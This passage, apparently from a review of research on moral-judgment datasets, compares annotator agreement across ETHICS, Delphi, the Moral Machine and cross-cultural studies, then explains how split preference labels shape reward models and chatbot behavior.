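The logarithmic penalty, which developers also use to train reward models, allows a fairer comparison between the two tasks. On pairs, a model that always gave each action a 50 percent chance would have an average penalty of 0.693. The oracle would reach 0.498, and RoBERTa reached 0.566, about 65 percent of the way from that baseline to the oracle. On stories, a model that ignored the text and always predicted the forum's overall mix of verdicts would have an average penalty of roughly 1.13. The oracle would reach 0.742, and RoBERTa reached 1.030, only about a quarter of the way.

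Lourie and colleagues suspect that complicated narratives caused more trouble than basic ethics did, which fits the results. A story may involve several people, each with excuses, while a single word can often settle which of two short phrases describes the worse action. For example, an action described with the word "lying" was the worse of its pair in 132 of 180 cases.

The oracle's penalties also indicate how much people disagree on unfiltered items. The penalty of 0.498 for pairs corresponds to an 80 to 20 split in the population. The 0.742 for stories corresponds to a split of about 70, 25 and 5 percent among three verdicts. These penalties are averages over clear and disputed items, but they imply far less agreement than the 95 percent that ETHICS requires of stories from the same forum.

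The researchers had 1,000 more people judge the same 20 pairs to find out what kind of disagreement this was. If people differed mainly in a few general traits, such as how much weight they give to loyalty or harm, a person's answers to some pairs should help predict the rest. A model with a few such traits explained little more than one that treated every answer as unrelated. Much of the disagreement may therefore be noise, or it may come from views about particular acts that don't form a broad pattern. Noise is likely because the actions were paired at random, and often neither is clearly worse. Nobody judged the same pair twice, so the data can't show which explanation is right.

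### Delphi and its inherited judgments

In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a model that gives a short moral verdict on any situation a user types in. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) report in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* that the public demonstration received more than four million queries. The team trained Delphi on the Commonsense Norm Bank, 1.7 million judgments they assembled from existing datasets, including the short commonsense part of ETHICS.

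The number overstates how many separate decisions people made. Nearly 90 percent of the collection comes from Social Chemistry, a set of rules of thumb such as "it is kind to protect the feelings of others". The team used software to turn each rule into several examples. For instance, the software could reverse that rule to "it is rude to protect the feelings of others" and label it as a statement people disagree with. These variants help a model handle different phrasings, but they add no information about what people think.

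*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), a later journal version, gives the fullest results. Crowdworkers accepted 92.8 percent of Delphi's answers on 1,000 held-out examples. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, scored 79.5 percent without any examples to learn from. The comparison favors Delphi, which had trained on the same kind of item and style of answer. Accepting an answer as plausible is easier than arriving at it independently, so the 92.8 percent is not comparable to the agreement rates in earlier sections.

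With 0.1 percent of the training examples, Delphi scored 86.9 percent on an automatic version of the test, and the full set raised this only to 93.2 percent. Most of what could be learned from the labels was evidently simple and repeated many times. The automatic test also merged "good" with "up to you", so it mainly measured whether Delphi could recognize acts that people condemn.

Delphi could often adjust to context as well. It classified killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. The researchers wrote 259 situations that add details to a simple act. Delphi's verdict always moved in the same direction as people's, and 74.5 percent of the time it moved by a similar amount.

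Delphi's failures were also easy to find. *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, a Carnegie Council essay, lists its verdicts on spending for one's own children's Christmas presents, which rated $15 as reasonable, $15 million as okay and $15 billion as wasteful. Users soon got it to produce racist and sexist statements and even approval of genocide, and within days the website carried a disclaimer.

To measure bias more systematically, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 human rights with 213 social groups and asked Delphi about each combination, such as whether poor people have the right to own property. Delphi denied the right in 1.3 percent of cases, most often for poor or homeless people and for people from regions in conflict. When the researchers added "should", as in "poor people should have the right to own property", the rate fell to 0.2 percent. Without "should", the sentence can also be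 read as describing actual conditions, and in many places poor people do struggle to hold on to property. Some of the apparent prejudice may therefore come from ambiguous wording.

More labels corrected some of the errors. The team selected about 78,000 queries from the public demonstration, many of them about race, gender and other identities, and had at least three annotators check each answer. A model trained with these corrections failed on 0.7 percent of the rights statements instead of 1.3 percent. Correcting other errors would require different annotators. For example, Delphi judged eating with the left hand in India to be normal, although many people there consider it unclean.

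### The case against averaging moral views

Talat, Blix and colleagues questioned the whole Delphi project within weeks in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), and extended the argument in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022). One objection concerns what the labels measure. Delphi's verdict on drinking soy milk with a soy allergy was "it's bad", and it advised both Mormons and pregnant women against coffee. The answers about allergy and pregnancy are health advice and the answer about Mormons is a religious rule, but Delphi used the same moral vocabulary for all three. A model can predict such labels very well without anyone knowing which kind of "bad" it has learned.

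Talat and colleagues' central objection is that the majority can be wrong about morality, even though averaging a crowd's guesses can come close to the true weight of an ox. Prejudice against Roma people is common in much of Europe, and in some areas most people share it, so a model trained on local judgments could learn it. Talat and colleagues add that societies correct such views through argument, and that a machine issuing the majority's verdicts leaves no room for anyone to object, which they call "populism without democracy".

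They also reject the defense that Delphi merely describes what people think. A survey shows that most respondents consider an act wrong, but Delphi's output is that the act is wrong, which is a prescription whatever its makers intended.

In the journal version, Jiang and colleagues answer some of these criticisms and concede others. They defend mixing kinds of norm by citing research in moral psychology that finds no coherent line between morality and social convention. They argue that learning from many people's judgments leaves less room for the researchers' own values than writing rules would. They also cite evidence from anthropology, law and psychology that moral systems share important features, so disagreement on some matters doesn't make the effort hopeless.

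Delphi's developers now describe its annotators as mainly educated, white Americans. Their first preprint had called the judgments "diverse", a description to which Talat and colleagues objected. The developers also say that Delphi is not ready to guide anyone's decisions. Their proposed remedy comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who held that ethics should use principles to correct common judgments and use those judgments to test the principles. One version of Delphi checks the model's verdicts against ten written moral rules and looks for the most consistent overall answer. It did 3.7 percent better on deliberately provocative questions and 2 percent worse on ordinary ones.

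Principles are needed only if the labels can be wrong, so proposing that remedy means accepting much of the criticism. Talat and colleagues give no reason to doubt that the labels record what these annotators thought. Delphi is strong evidence that a model can learn the everyday verdicts of one population, but agreement among the annotators cannot establish whether those verdicts deserve authority.

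### Moral dilemmas with their votes and reasons

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) uses newer posts from the forum behind Scruples and records commenters' reasons as well as their votes. Its Moral Dilemma Dataset contains 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 judgments, or about 32 per dilemma. In one dilemma, the poster can afford to pay for a brother's graduate school but has two children to support.

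Chatbots are trained on a great deal of Reddit text and could repeat memorized verdicts, so the researchers had a language model retell each story without the forum's typical phrasing. They then asked the model three times whether the result still resembled a post from the forum, and dropped any story it flagged at least once. This left 7.2 percent of the original 22,451 stories. Readers of the originals and readers of the retellings gave the same answers to factual questions 86 to 92 percent of the time, so the retellings are mostly faithful. However, forum users voted on the original wording, and a small change of emphasis could affect the verdict in a close case.

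This selection may have changed the mix of stories, although it wasn't based on agreement. The researchers report that 63 percent of the comments blame the story's author, compared with 30 percent of the votes in Scruples. Their count may contain an error, because the shares for the two verdicts they kept add up to only 90 percent.

Russo and colleagues asked ten language models for as many verdicts on each dilemma as there were human votes, then compared each model's share of "acceptable" verdicts with the human share. If 70 percent of people find an act acceptable and a model accepts it 95 percent of the time, the gap is 0.25. The best models, which came from OpenAI, had an average gap of 0.25. Pooling the verdicts of all the models reduced the average gap to 0.22. Models told to answer as users of particular ages and genders did no better than the best models answering normally, which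 is consistent with the weak link between demographics and harm ratings in PluriHarms.

Models came close to the human shares where at least 90 percent of people agreed, and did progressively worse as agreement fell. On the most evenly split dilemmas, the gap was about 0.34 for OpenAI's models, as if they had voted 84 to 16 where people voted 50 to 50. With some 32 votes on each side, chance alone would produce a gap of up to about 0.1, so it doesn't explain most of the difference. The models tested, which include o1 and o3-mini, are now well behind the best available, and newer ones may do better. But Hendrycks and colleagues also found, six years earlier and with much weaker models, that predicting shared verdicts is easier than recognizing where people disagree.

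All these datasets draw on a small pool of material, so their consistency is less impressive. The same Reddit forum supplied Scruples, the Moral Dilemma Dataset, the long stories in ETHICS and many of the situations in Social Chemistry. Its users volunteer to judge strangers, and they may agree or disagree about different things than the public does.

### Verdicts and the values behind them

Labels can also record which value a text expresses, such as honesty or care, instead of whether an act was wrong. Values are harder to label consistently. Two readers may agree with a comment that a brother should pay the school fees, and both may see concern for family in it. One may still label that value "care" and the other "compassion", with nothing in the comment to show which label is right.

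ETHICS avoids the difficulty through its choice of alternatives. In the virtue task, annotators saw a scene with one fitting trait and nine others, eight of them picked at random. If someone holds an elevator door for a running man, "polite" clearly fits, and "mad", "shy" and "fearful" are easy to reject. The researchers still required all three relabelers to agree, a stricter rule than for most of the other tasks. Agreement that the person holding the door is polite rather than fearful is weak evidence that people could agree on polite rather than kind.

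For the Moral Dilemma Dataset, a language model extracted values from the human and machine-written reasons, producing 3,783 different expressions, many nearly identical. Automatic grouping gave 73 clusters with little coherence, scoring 0.09 on a scale where 1 is best. After another model relabeled the clusters and five people revised them, four of the five agreed on the same 60 values. Their agreement was on the list of values, not on which value each comment expresses.

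In the study, the ten most common values in the chatbots' reasons made up 81.6 percent of all the values they gave, while the top ten for Reddit users made up only 35.2 percent. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3 percent of the chatbots' values and 5.5 percent of people's. A difference that large probably means the chatbots do justify themselves with a narrower range of values. But the exact percentages depend on how the extraction model divided comments among overlapping values such as "care", "compassion" and "well-being", which appear separately in both top tens. Chatbots also tend to write in stock phrases, which the extraction model may sort more uniformly than Reddit users' loose comments.

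Russo and colleagues then used the human values to steer the models. For each dilemma, they sampled a set of values in proportion to how often people mention them on that topic, and told the model to reason from those. This improved the match with human verdicts by 64.3 percent. Some of the gain may have come from making the models' answers more varied, which would bring them closer to human verdicts on any dilemma where people are split. Comparing the method with one that assigns values at random would show how much the value labels contributed.

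## Which judgments hold across countries

Most of the moral judgments in the previous section came from English speakers, many of them American, so some of their agreement may reflect similar upbringings. Researchers can check this by comparing countries, but they first have to decide what counts as the same judgment.

Suppose people in two countries say whether it is acceptable to lie to spare a friend's feelings, to get a day off work and to win a court case. In the first country 90, 60 and 30 percent accept these lies, and in the second 70, 40 and 10 percent do. Both countries rank the three lies in the same order, but approval of each is 20 points lower in the second, so a majority vote would call the lie about work acceptable in the first country and unacceptable in the second. If the second country's word for "lie" also covers polite evasions, the two groups have answered different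 questions.

Two countries can agree on how they rank cases, how much they approve of them, or what they take the question to mean. Labels that compare two acts or answers mainly record rankings, while verdicts and harm ratings record levels of approval or harm. A developer who wants a chatbot to refuse requests above a certain level of harm needs labels that record levels.

### One ranking at different levels

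The trolley problem shows the difference between ranking and level. A man can save five people from a runaway trolley at the cost of one life. In Switch, he diverts the trolley onto another track, where it kills one worker. In Loop, he also diverts it, but the five survive only because the worker's body stops the trolley. In Footbridge, he has to push a large man into its path. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports answers from 70,000 visitors to a website in ten languages. Each visitor judged all three versions in random order, and every country in the analysis had at least 200 of them.

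In all 42 countries, people accepted the sacrifice most often in Switch (81 percent on average), less often in Loop (72 percent) and least often in Footbridge (51 percent). People often change their answers to such dilemmas within a week, but averaging over hundreds of people cancels out much of that noise. The ranking describes countries rather than individuals, since someone who accepts all three sacrifices, or none, expresses no ranking.

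The researchers also checked whether the gaps between versions were the same size in every country. If they were, estimates from small samples would scatter around the true gap, and estimates from large samples would lie close to it. The gap between Switch and Loop fit this pattern, so most of the differences between countries were probably sampling error. But the gap between Loop and Footbridge varied more among countries with large samples than among those with small ones, which suggests that culture affects how much worse people find it to push the man.

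Approval varied widely across countries. Americans accepted sacrifice much more often than people in China or Japan. But the United States was among the most accepting Western countries, and China and Japan were among the least accepting Eastern ones, so earlier studies that compared only these countries may have exaggerated the difference between East and West.

Awad and colleagues found that acceptance of sacrifice was higher in societies with more relational mobility, meaning those where people can form new relationships more easily. Across the 23 countries with data, the correlation was 0.67 for Switch, 0.56 for Loop and 0.64 for Footbridge. Their explanation is that people who endorse sacrifice seem less trustworthy to others, and that this does them more harm where friends are hard to replace. The pattern came mostly from a few Asian countries, and the 95 percent interval for Switch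 runs from 0.36 to 0.85, so the strength of the link is uncertain. *Small-scale utilitarianism* also reports high acceptance of sacrifice in a farming population in Nicaragua. Small communities of this kind tend to be close-knit, so under this explanation acceptance should be low there, unless relationships are easier to replace than one would expect.

If the explanation is right, some people may hide their approval of sacrifice, while others may come to find the idea unthinkable. Both groups would give the same labels, but only the second group's labels would match their private beliefs.

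The visitors chose to take part in a viral online experiment, and the researchers estimate that a third of them were young, college-educated men. The levels are therefore a poor guide to what whole populations think. The ranking has better support, because earlier studies with other samples had mostly found it too. One used random samples of 1,000 people and found the small difference between Switch and Loop in the United States, China and Russia. Another found that Switch ranked above Loop in 17 of 19 countries, and the two exceptions had small samples and differences that could easily be due to chance.

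### Crashes with a self-driving car

The same website is better known for asking what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail and it must kill one of two groups. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza et al., 2018) analyzed nearly 40 million of these decisions from 233 countries and territories. The software randomly varied the groups' ages, sizes and other features, so the researchers could estimate how much each feature changed a group's chance of being spared, averaged over the other features.

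For age, the difference was 0.49. Since the car always spares exactly one group, users must have saved the younger group about three times in four. If every such dilemma split 75 to 25, two users would agree only about 62 percent of the time, even though this is one of the strongest preferences in the study.

The researchers grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents into three clusters by similarity in their nine preferences. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern one includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one consists of Latin America, France and some territories once under French leadership. The table follows the order of strength given in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, an article on public attitudes and ethics.

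| Preference, strongest first | How it varied between countries |
|---|---|
| Humans over pets | Weaker in the Southern cluster |
| More lives over fewer | Stronger in individualist countries |
| Young over old | Weaker in the Eastern cluster, stronger in the Southern |
| Lawful over unlawful pedestrians | Similar in all clusters, but stronger in richer countries with stronger institutions |
| High over low social status | Weaker in the Eastern cluster, stronger in the Southern and in unequal countries |
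| Fit over less fit | Strong in the Southern cluster |
| Women over men | Strong in the Southern cluster and where women's health prospects are better |
| Pedestrians over passengers | Similarly weak in all clusters |
| Staying on course over swerving | Weak overall |

The clusters differ mainly in how strongly they hold the same preferences. The Southern cluster's preference for humans over pets, for example, is weaker than elsewhere, but it still favors humans. Before grouping the countries, the researchers rescaled each preference by how much countries differed on it, so a preference on which countries nearly agreed could separate the clusters as easily as one on which they differed widely.

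Nearly 500,000 users also reported their age, gender, education, income, politics and religion. None of these traits reversed any of the nine preferences, and their effects were small. Country characteristics were more informative. For instance, people in countries with more economic inequality treated rich and poor characters more unequally. Random noise in individual answers would not correlate with national statistics, so at least some of the differences between countries are probably real. However, the data can't show how consistently individual users answered, because the dilemmas came from about 26 million possible combinations and hardly anyone would have seen the same one twice.

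Widespread agreement also doesn't settle what a self-driving car should do. The preference for sparing the young was one of the three strongest worldwide, but in 2017 a German government commission on automated driving had ruled out any distinction by age. Awad and colleagues argue only that governments should expect to have to explain themselves if they go against the public on this.

### Cooperation and intention in small-scale societies

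Website visitors have internet access and some shared exposure to global media, which could make countries look more alike than they are. Anthropologists have studied communities with much less of either. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, searched the ethnographic records of 60 societies for moral judgments about seven kinds of cooperation: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favors, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting others' property. Every judgment they found was positive. Most of the seven appeared in most of the societies, and they were equally common in every region.

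This is strong evidence that people nearly everywhere regard these behaviors as good, but it doesn't show how they rank the seven when they conflict, as when an official must choose between giving a job to a cousin and to the best candidate. A developer would most need labels for those conflicts. The records are also ethnographers' accounts, so a moral rule that nobody wrote down would be missing. In their supplement, Curry and colleagues cite a survey in India, Indonesia, Iran, Italy, the United States and Yugoslavia that comes closer to testing how people rank moral judgments. It found general agreement about the relative seriousness of antisocial offenses and how much punishment they deserve.

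Judgments about an offender's intent are a harder test of agreement across countries, because legal systems and psychological studies in Western countries give intent great weight. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, told short stories to 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders or gardeners, and the others were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a rural European community. In the stories someone hit a person, poisoned a well, stole a bag or broke a food taboo. In some versions the offender acted deliberately or had a motive, while in others the offender acted by accident or had a reason not to do it. Participants rated how bad the act was, how much punishment it deserved and how it would affect the offender's reputation.

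Overall, the odds of a judgment one step harsher on the five-point scale were about five times as high when the act was intentional. The effect was largest in the two Western societies and was not statistically significant among the Himba or on the Fijian island of Yasawa. Intention multiplied the odds by 20 for theft, by 7 for poisoning and by only 1.5 for the food taboo.

The study averaged only about 32 people per society, so finding no significant effect in two societies doesn't show that intention is irrelevant there. A second set of stories suggests that intention sometimes matters, or at least that the reasons for an act do. People in virtually every society, including Yasawa, judged a man much less harshly for hitting someone if he was defending himself or had to get past the person to put out a fire. No society excused a man for sincerely believing that it was praiseworthy to hit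 a weak person to toughen him up. Honest mistakes and insanity were strong excuses in Los Angeles but not in Yasawa.

Barrett later argued for a narrower reading of these results in *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* (Barrett and Saxe, 2021). Barrett and Saxe conclude that every known society considers mental states in some contexts but not others. In Madagascar, for example, people say that incest brings disaster whether or not the couple knew they were related, but they distinguish clearly between breaking a neighbor's bucket by accident and breaking it on purpose. American law likewise punishes speeding regardless of the driver's intent.

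The examples are convincing, but one of the statistical arguments is weaker. It is that societies differed more than twice as much in how they judged the various offenses as in how much weight they gave intention (a variance of 0.64 compared with 0.26). But the larger variance is in how bad people thought each offense was, regardless of intent. The variances that do concern intention are much closer: 0.26 for overall differences between societies, 0.25 for differences between offenses that the societies share, and 0.23 for differences specific to one offense in one society. Context therefore matters a great deal, but overall differences between societies remain.

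Some differences in strictness between places are fairly simple, but others depend on who is involved. In *High economic inequality is linked to greater moralization*, Kirkland, Van Lange and colleagues (2024) found across 41 regions that people in more unequal places judged everyday acts slightly more harshly. A developer could in principle correct for this by shifting all the ratings from a region. But in *Do Social Relationships Influence Moral Judgment?* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2025), Chinese participants were stricter than Americans about wrongs involving a superior, a colleague or a salesperson, and Americans were stricter about wrongs involving a parent, so no single correction would make the two countries' labels match.

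A pattern of judgment shared across societies can still make labels depend on where annotators live. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* reports that people in five small-scale and two large societies tended to condemn wrongs less when the acts happened far away or long ago, or when local authorities approved of them. Annotators who judge stories from another country may therefore be more lenient than the people who live there, though the study did not test annotation.

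### Agreement about which arguments apply

People with opposite opinions on an issue may still agree on which arguments support each side. Supporters of assisted dying tend to appeal to freedom, and opponents to the sacred value of life, but each side can usually recognize the other's argument. Pontus Strimling and colleagues developed a way to measure this. Participants give their opinion on an issue, tick the arguments that support it, and then tick the arguments they would expect from someone with the opposite opinion. The share of people who tick an argument is its applicability score for that opinion.

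*Different Populations Agree on Which Moral Arguments Underlie Which Opinions* (Vartanova, Eriksson and colleagues, 2021) used this method with 568 Americans and 98 questions from a long-running national survey. The arguments covered eight concerns, such as harm, fairness, liberty and purity. Each concern had a score for each of the two positions on a question, which gave 1,568 scores to compare between groups.

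An ordinary correlation would not have been enough, because it ignores differences in level. The two countries in the example about lying have a correlation of exactly 1, although one approves of every lie 20 points more often. The researchers therefore used the concordance correlation coefficient, which also falls when one group's scores are higher overall or more spread out:

CCC = 2 × covariance / (variance₁ + variance₂ + (mean₁ − mean₂)²)

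In the lying example, both variances and the covariance are 600, and the means differ by 20. The coefficient is therefore (2 × 600)/(600 + 600 + 20²), or 0.75. Sampling error also lowers the coefficient, so the researchers pooled the two groups, split them at random 1,000 times, and used the average coefficient as the standard for perfect agreement.

Scores were largely similar for women and men, young and old, liberals and conservatives, and people with more and less education. The same was true in Britain, and similar surveys in Israel and Brazil showed that scores were also largely similar between countries. Vartanova and colleagues caution that results from four countries can't establish a universal pattern. The participants were recruited online, and the questions came from American and British surveys, so participants may have recognized arguments they had often heard in public debates.

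The finding is about agreement between groups. If 60 percent of liberals and 60 percent of conservatives think fairness applies to an issue, the groups match perfectly even though people within each group disagree. The finding is therefore compatible with individual MultiPref annotators disagreeing about which answer was more helpful or truthful. But it suggests that labels recording which considerations apply to a case could carry over between populations better than labels recording the verdict.

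### When the question changes its meaning

All these comparisons assume that people in different places are answering the same question. Psychologists call this condition measurement invariance. It holds if two people who see the same quality in an answer are equally likely to give it a particular label, whichever group they belong to:

P(label | quality, group) = P(label | quality)

Suppose a user writes that their dog has died and asks what to do next. One answer explains burial and cremation, and the other mainly offers sympathy. Annotators in one country take "helpful" to mean informative, and 80 percent of them choose the explanation. Annotators in another take it to mean comforting, and 80 percent choose the sympathy. The two groups might have agreed if they had been asked which answer was more informative and which was more comforting, even though their labels make them appear to want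 different chatbots.

A retest can't show whether annotators in different countries disagree because they interpret "helpful" differently or because their values differ. People interpret the word the same way the second time, so the disagreement persists in either case. Hiring more annotators doesn't help either, because it only makes each country's average more precise.

Different readings can also produce false agreement. If one answer is both more informative and more comforting, annotators in both countries will choose it, whichever quality they judge by. The labels will look universal until annotators compare answers in which the two qualities conflict. Moral rules can also hide differences. Awad and colleagues note that every culture prohibits some kinds of homicide, but cultures differ on what counts as self-defense or provocation. Nearly everyone would agree that unjustified killing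 is wrong, because each person can decide which killings are justified.

Specific questions reduce the risk that people in different countries will interpret a question differently. Barrett and colleagues described a specific attack instead of asking about self-defense in general, and they also asked whether the act was intentional and how it affected the victim. Researchers can use these answers to tell whether two societies judge the same story differently or understood it differently. A developer could also ask annotators to rate separately how informative and how comforting an answer is, or include a few answers whose qualities are obvious and check whether every group rates them alike.

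Annotators in different countries sometimes understand the words in the same way but use the rating scale differently. If those in one country avoid the ends of a 100-point scale, their approval levels will differ from those elsewhere even when their views are the same. The order in which they rank the items can still be the same, which is another reason to trust rankings across countries more than levels.

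People may also interpret a question differently when it concerns their own culture. In *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026), participants from five countries decided whether someone should follow a local custom or a personal preference. In one such scenario, an Indian custom of waiting for the host to begin a meal conflicts with a wish to eat while the food is hot. Participants agreed with one another least when they judged situations in their own culture. This may be because outsiders know only the rule, while insiders also know when people ignore it. If so, foreign annotators would produce more consistent but less accurate labels about a culture.

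### Whether a group shares one answer key

A country's average doesn't show whether its people share a view or are divided. Anthropologists can tell these apart with cultural consensus theory, which Romney, Weller and Batchelder introduced in 1986. The method works like grading an exam without the answer key. If students work independently, those who know the material will often agree because they are all giving the correct answers, while those who guess will agree with others only by chance.

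In the simplest version, people answer true-or-false questions. Person i knows the culture's answer to a question with probability D_i, called their competence, and otherwise guesses. Two people are certain to match if both know the answer, and they match half the time if at least one is guessing:

P(match) = D_i D_j + (1 − D_i D_j)/2

Rearranging gives 2P(match) − 1 = D_i D_j, so agreement corrected for guessing is the product of two people's competences. Suppose Ana and Ben match on 86 percent of questions, Ana and Carla on 81.5 percent, and Ben and Carla on 78 percent. The corrected figures are 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. Multiplying the two that involve Ana and dividing by the third gives the square of her competence, 0.72 × 0.63/0.56 = 0.81. Her competence is therefore 0.9, and the same method gives 0.8 for Ben and 0.7 for Carla. The researcher can then estimate the answer key by giving more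 weight to the answers of more competent people.

With more people, the method fits one set of competences to the whole table of agreement. If that set explains most of the variation, the group probably shares an answer key. If the group contains subgroups with different keys, a second pattern should appear. "Competence" here means only closeness to the shared answers, which may be wrong.

Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, applied a version of the theory to the World Values Survey, a large international study of beliefs. They chose five countries with little ethnic diversity, such as Japan and Greece, and five with more, such as Peru and the United States. They compared people's answers in 12 areas with those of ten language models prompted to answer as people from each country would.

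The models matched the human consensus more closely in some areas than in others. On religious values, their consensus answer was the same as the human one on every question in the more diverse countries and on 80 percent of questions in the less diverse ones. On political culture, the two matched on 24 percent of questions in the more diverse countries and 49 percent in the less diverse ones. Part of this gap may come from the answer scales, because some of the political questions have ten options, which makes an exact match less likely. In 18 of the 24 combinations of area and country group, the models also agreed with one another more closely than people did, so they tended to understate how much people differ even where they gave the typical human answer.

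Pothugunta and Lalor measure agreement by correlating people's survey answers, so someone who rates everything two points higher than a neighbor counts as agreeing perfectly. Their consensus is therefore closer to a shared ranking than to shared ratings. They also ignore whether a person's competence score is positive or negative. If half a country gave exactly the opposite answers to the other half, one pattern would explain all the variation and everyone would appear fully competent. The estimated consensus would then fall in the middle of the scale, where nobody answered. Real surveys are seldom that polarized, but a high score is not proof of consensus without a check for opposing camps.

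Some survey questions also have no culturally correct answer. The happiness and well-being section, for example, includes questions about how often a family has gone without food or medicine. People answer these differently because their lives differ, so weak consensus on them is little evidence of what people value.

### Translation, online samples and English-only labels

Translation could create differences between countries by changing the meaning of a question. In the study of self-driving cars, the same three clusters appeared among users who looked only at the pictures, so wording was probably not the main cause. Spain also fell into the Western cluster with its European neighbors rather than with Spanish-speaking Latin America.

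Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, tested translation more directly. They machine-translated summaries of 14 novels, each from a different country, so that every summary was available in 14 languages. Three people then wrote the story's moral for each summary in each language, giving 588 morals. The morals were about as similar to one another whether people had read a translation or the original language. Morals from two readers of the same language were only slightly more alike than morals from readers of different languages, by 0.011 on a similarity scale where the average across languages was 0.42.

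This is reassuring about the gist of a story, but less so about single words such as "helpful" or "harmful", which a whole dataset may depend on. Language models scored the similarity, and they could miss subtle differences in values. The readers all came from Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, so they may have been more alike than people from their countries generally are.

Online recruitment can make countries look more alike or more different than they are. If a study reaches mainly young, educated internet users everywhere, it will probably understate the differences between countries. People excused honest mistakes least in Yasawa, where researchers had to collect answers in person. But if the samples differ in other ways, such as age, those differences can look cultural. In the comparison by Ding and colleagues, the Americans were 44 years old on average and the Chinese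 participants 28, so some of the apparent difference between countries could be generational.

Annotation in English narrows the sample further, because in many countries the people who can do it are more educated and more familiar with American culture than their neighbors. The Indian crowdworkers who closely matched the labels in ETHICS belong to such a group, so their answers can't show what Indians who don't read English would say. Translating the scenarios would reach more of those people, but developers would then need to check that words like "wrong" and "reasonable" keep their meaning in translation.

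## What a model learns when the labels are split

Developers usually train on split labels without knowing whether individuals waver or different people hold different views. This may only cost them money, but in the worst case the reward model gives its highest score to an answer that seriously harms a minority.

### When more labels are enough

Suppose one of two answers really is better, and each annotator independently picks the wrong one 20 percent of the time. A single label is right 80 percent of the time, a majority of three about 90 percent, and a majority of eleven about 99 percent. The only harm from this kind of noise is that accurate labels cost more, because each comparison needs more annotators.

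An error rate of 20 percent is realistic. Xu and Jurgens cite a finding that annotators contradicted themselves about 25 percent of the time across four language tasks. If there are two options and all the contradictions come from random slips, about 15 percent of labels are slips, because 2 × 0.15 × 0.85 is about 0.25.

A reward model also averages over similar pairs, so developers don't need eleven labels on every pair. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li and colleagues spent the same budget on either ten labels for each of 5,000 pairs or one label for each of 50,000. The models trained on single labels did better, which the researchers credit to the greater variety of prompts. But the two groups also used different training methods, and the labels came from an AI model playing different people, so the result is only suggestive.

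Averaging fails when most annotators make the same mistake. If an item misleads each annotator 60 percent of the time, the majority vote of eleven annotators is right only about 25 percent of the time.

Error rates also differ between items. *CleanRM* (2026) points out that people clearly prefer an answer that follows an explicit instruction to one that breaks it, but disagree when choosing between practical help and empathy because both answers can be reasonable. Methods for detecting wrong labels may mistake this disagreement for error. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) flags 39 percent of the labels in Anthropic's dataset as noise. If all of those were independent errors, two annotators would agree on only 52 percent of pairs, barely above the 50 percent expected by chance. The 39 percent probably includes many defensible choices between similar answers.

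### What a split does to the scores

Suppose 70 percent of the labels on a pair favor answer A over answer B. The best-fitting gap between the two scores is then ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. It is the same whether every labeler picks A 70 percent of the time, or 70 percent of labelers always pick A and the rest always pick B.

Majority voting before training removes even this record of the split, because a pair on which labelers split 70 to 30 gets the same label as one on which they all agreed. Every remaining label favors A, so widening the gap between the two scores always lowers the training penalty, and the gap grows until training ends or the developer limits the scores. This helps explain why the standard reward models in *Diverging Preferences* were as confident about disputed pairs as about agreed ones.

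Keeping every label preserves the split in the scores, but reinforcement learning can still remove it from the chatbot's behavior. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, start from a standard formula for the best chatbot under a given reward model:

P(A)/P(B) = (starting ratio) × exp(g/β)

Here β is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting point. If the chatbot starts out equally likely to give either answer and β is 1, it ends up giving A 70 percent of the time. If β is 0.1 instead, it gives A about 4,800 times for every time it gives B, the minority's answer.

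### Direction without strength

A comparison label records which answer someone prefers but not by how much. Suppose A is worth 1 point more than B to 70 percent of people, and 10 points less to the other 30 percent. B is better on average, by 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 1 = 2.3 points, but 70 percent of the labels favor A. The labels would be the same if the majority preferred A by 10 points and the minority preferred B by 1, but A would then be better on average, by 6.7 points. No training method can distinguish these two situations using only the labels. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove more generally that even unlimited comparisons don't always reveal which answer has the higher average value.

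Their example is a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Most users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US program for low-income students. Training on these users' labels makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which slightly improves the answers for most users but badly hurts the students who need it to afford college.

People waver more on close calls, so their wavering gives a little information about how strong their preferences are. If everyone in the 70/30 example chose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, those who prefer A by 1 point would pick it 73 percent of the time, and those who prefer B by 10 points would almost never pick A. The share for A would fall from 70 to 51 percent. But it would still be 51 percent if the minority preferred B by 100 points, because they would already choose B almost every time at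 10 points. Shirali and colleagues prove that anonymous labels aren't enough to determine the ranking by average value, even when annotators waver in this way.

The average is not obviously the right target either. It requires comparing how much different people care, and it lets a few people with extreme preferences outweigh everyone else, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous. Shirali and colleagues prefer the average but describe the choice of rule as a social and policy question. Developers who train on comparisons are already using such a rule, perhaps without knowing it.

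### The voting rule inside a reward model

That rule is the Borda count, which in this setting scores an answer by how often it would beat the alternatives:

Borda(a) = average over other answers b of P(a preferred to b)

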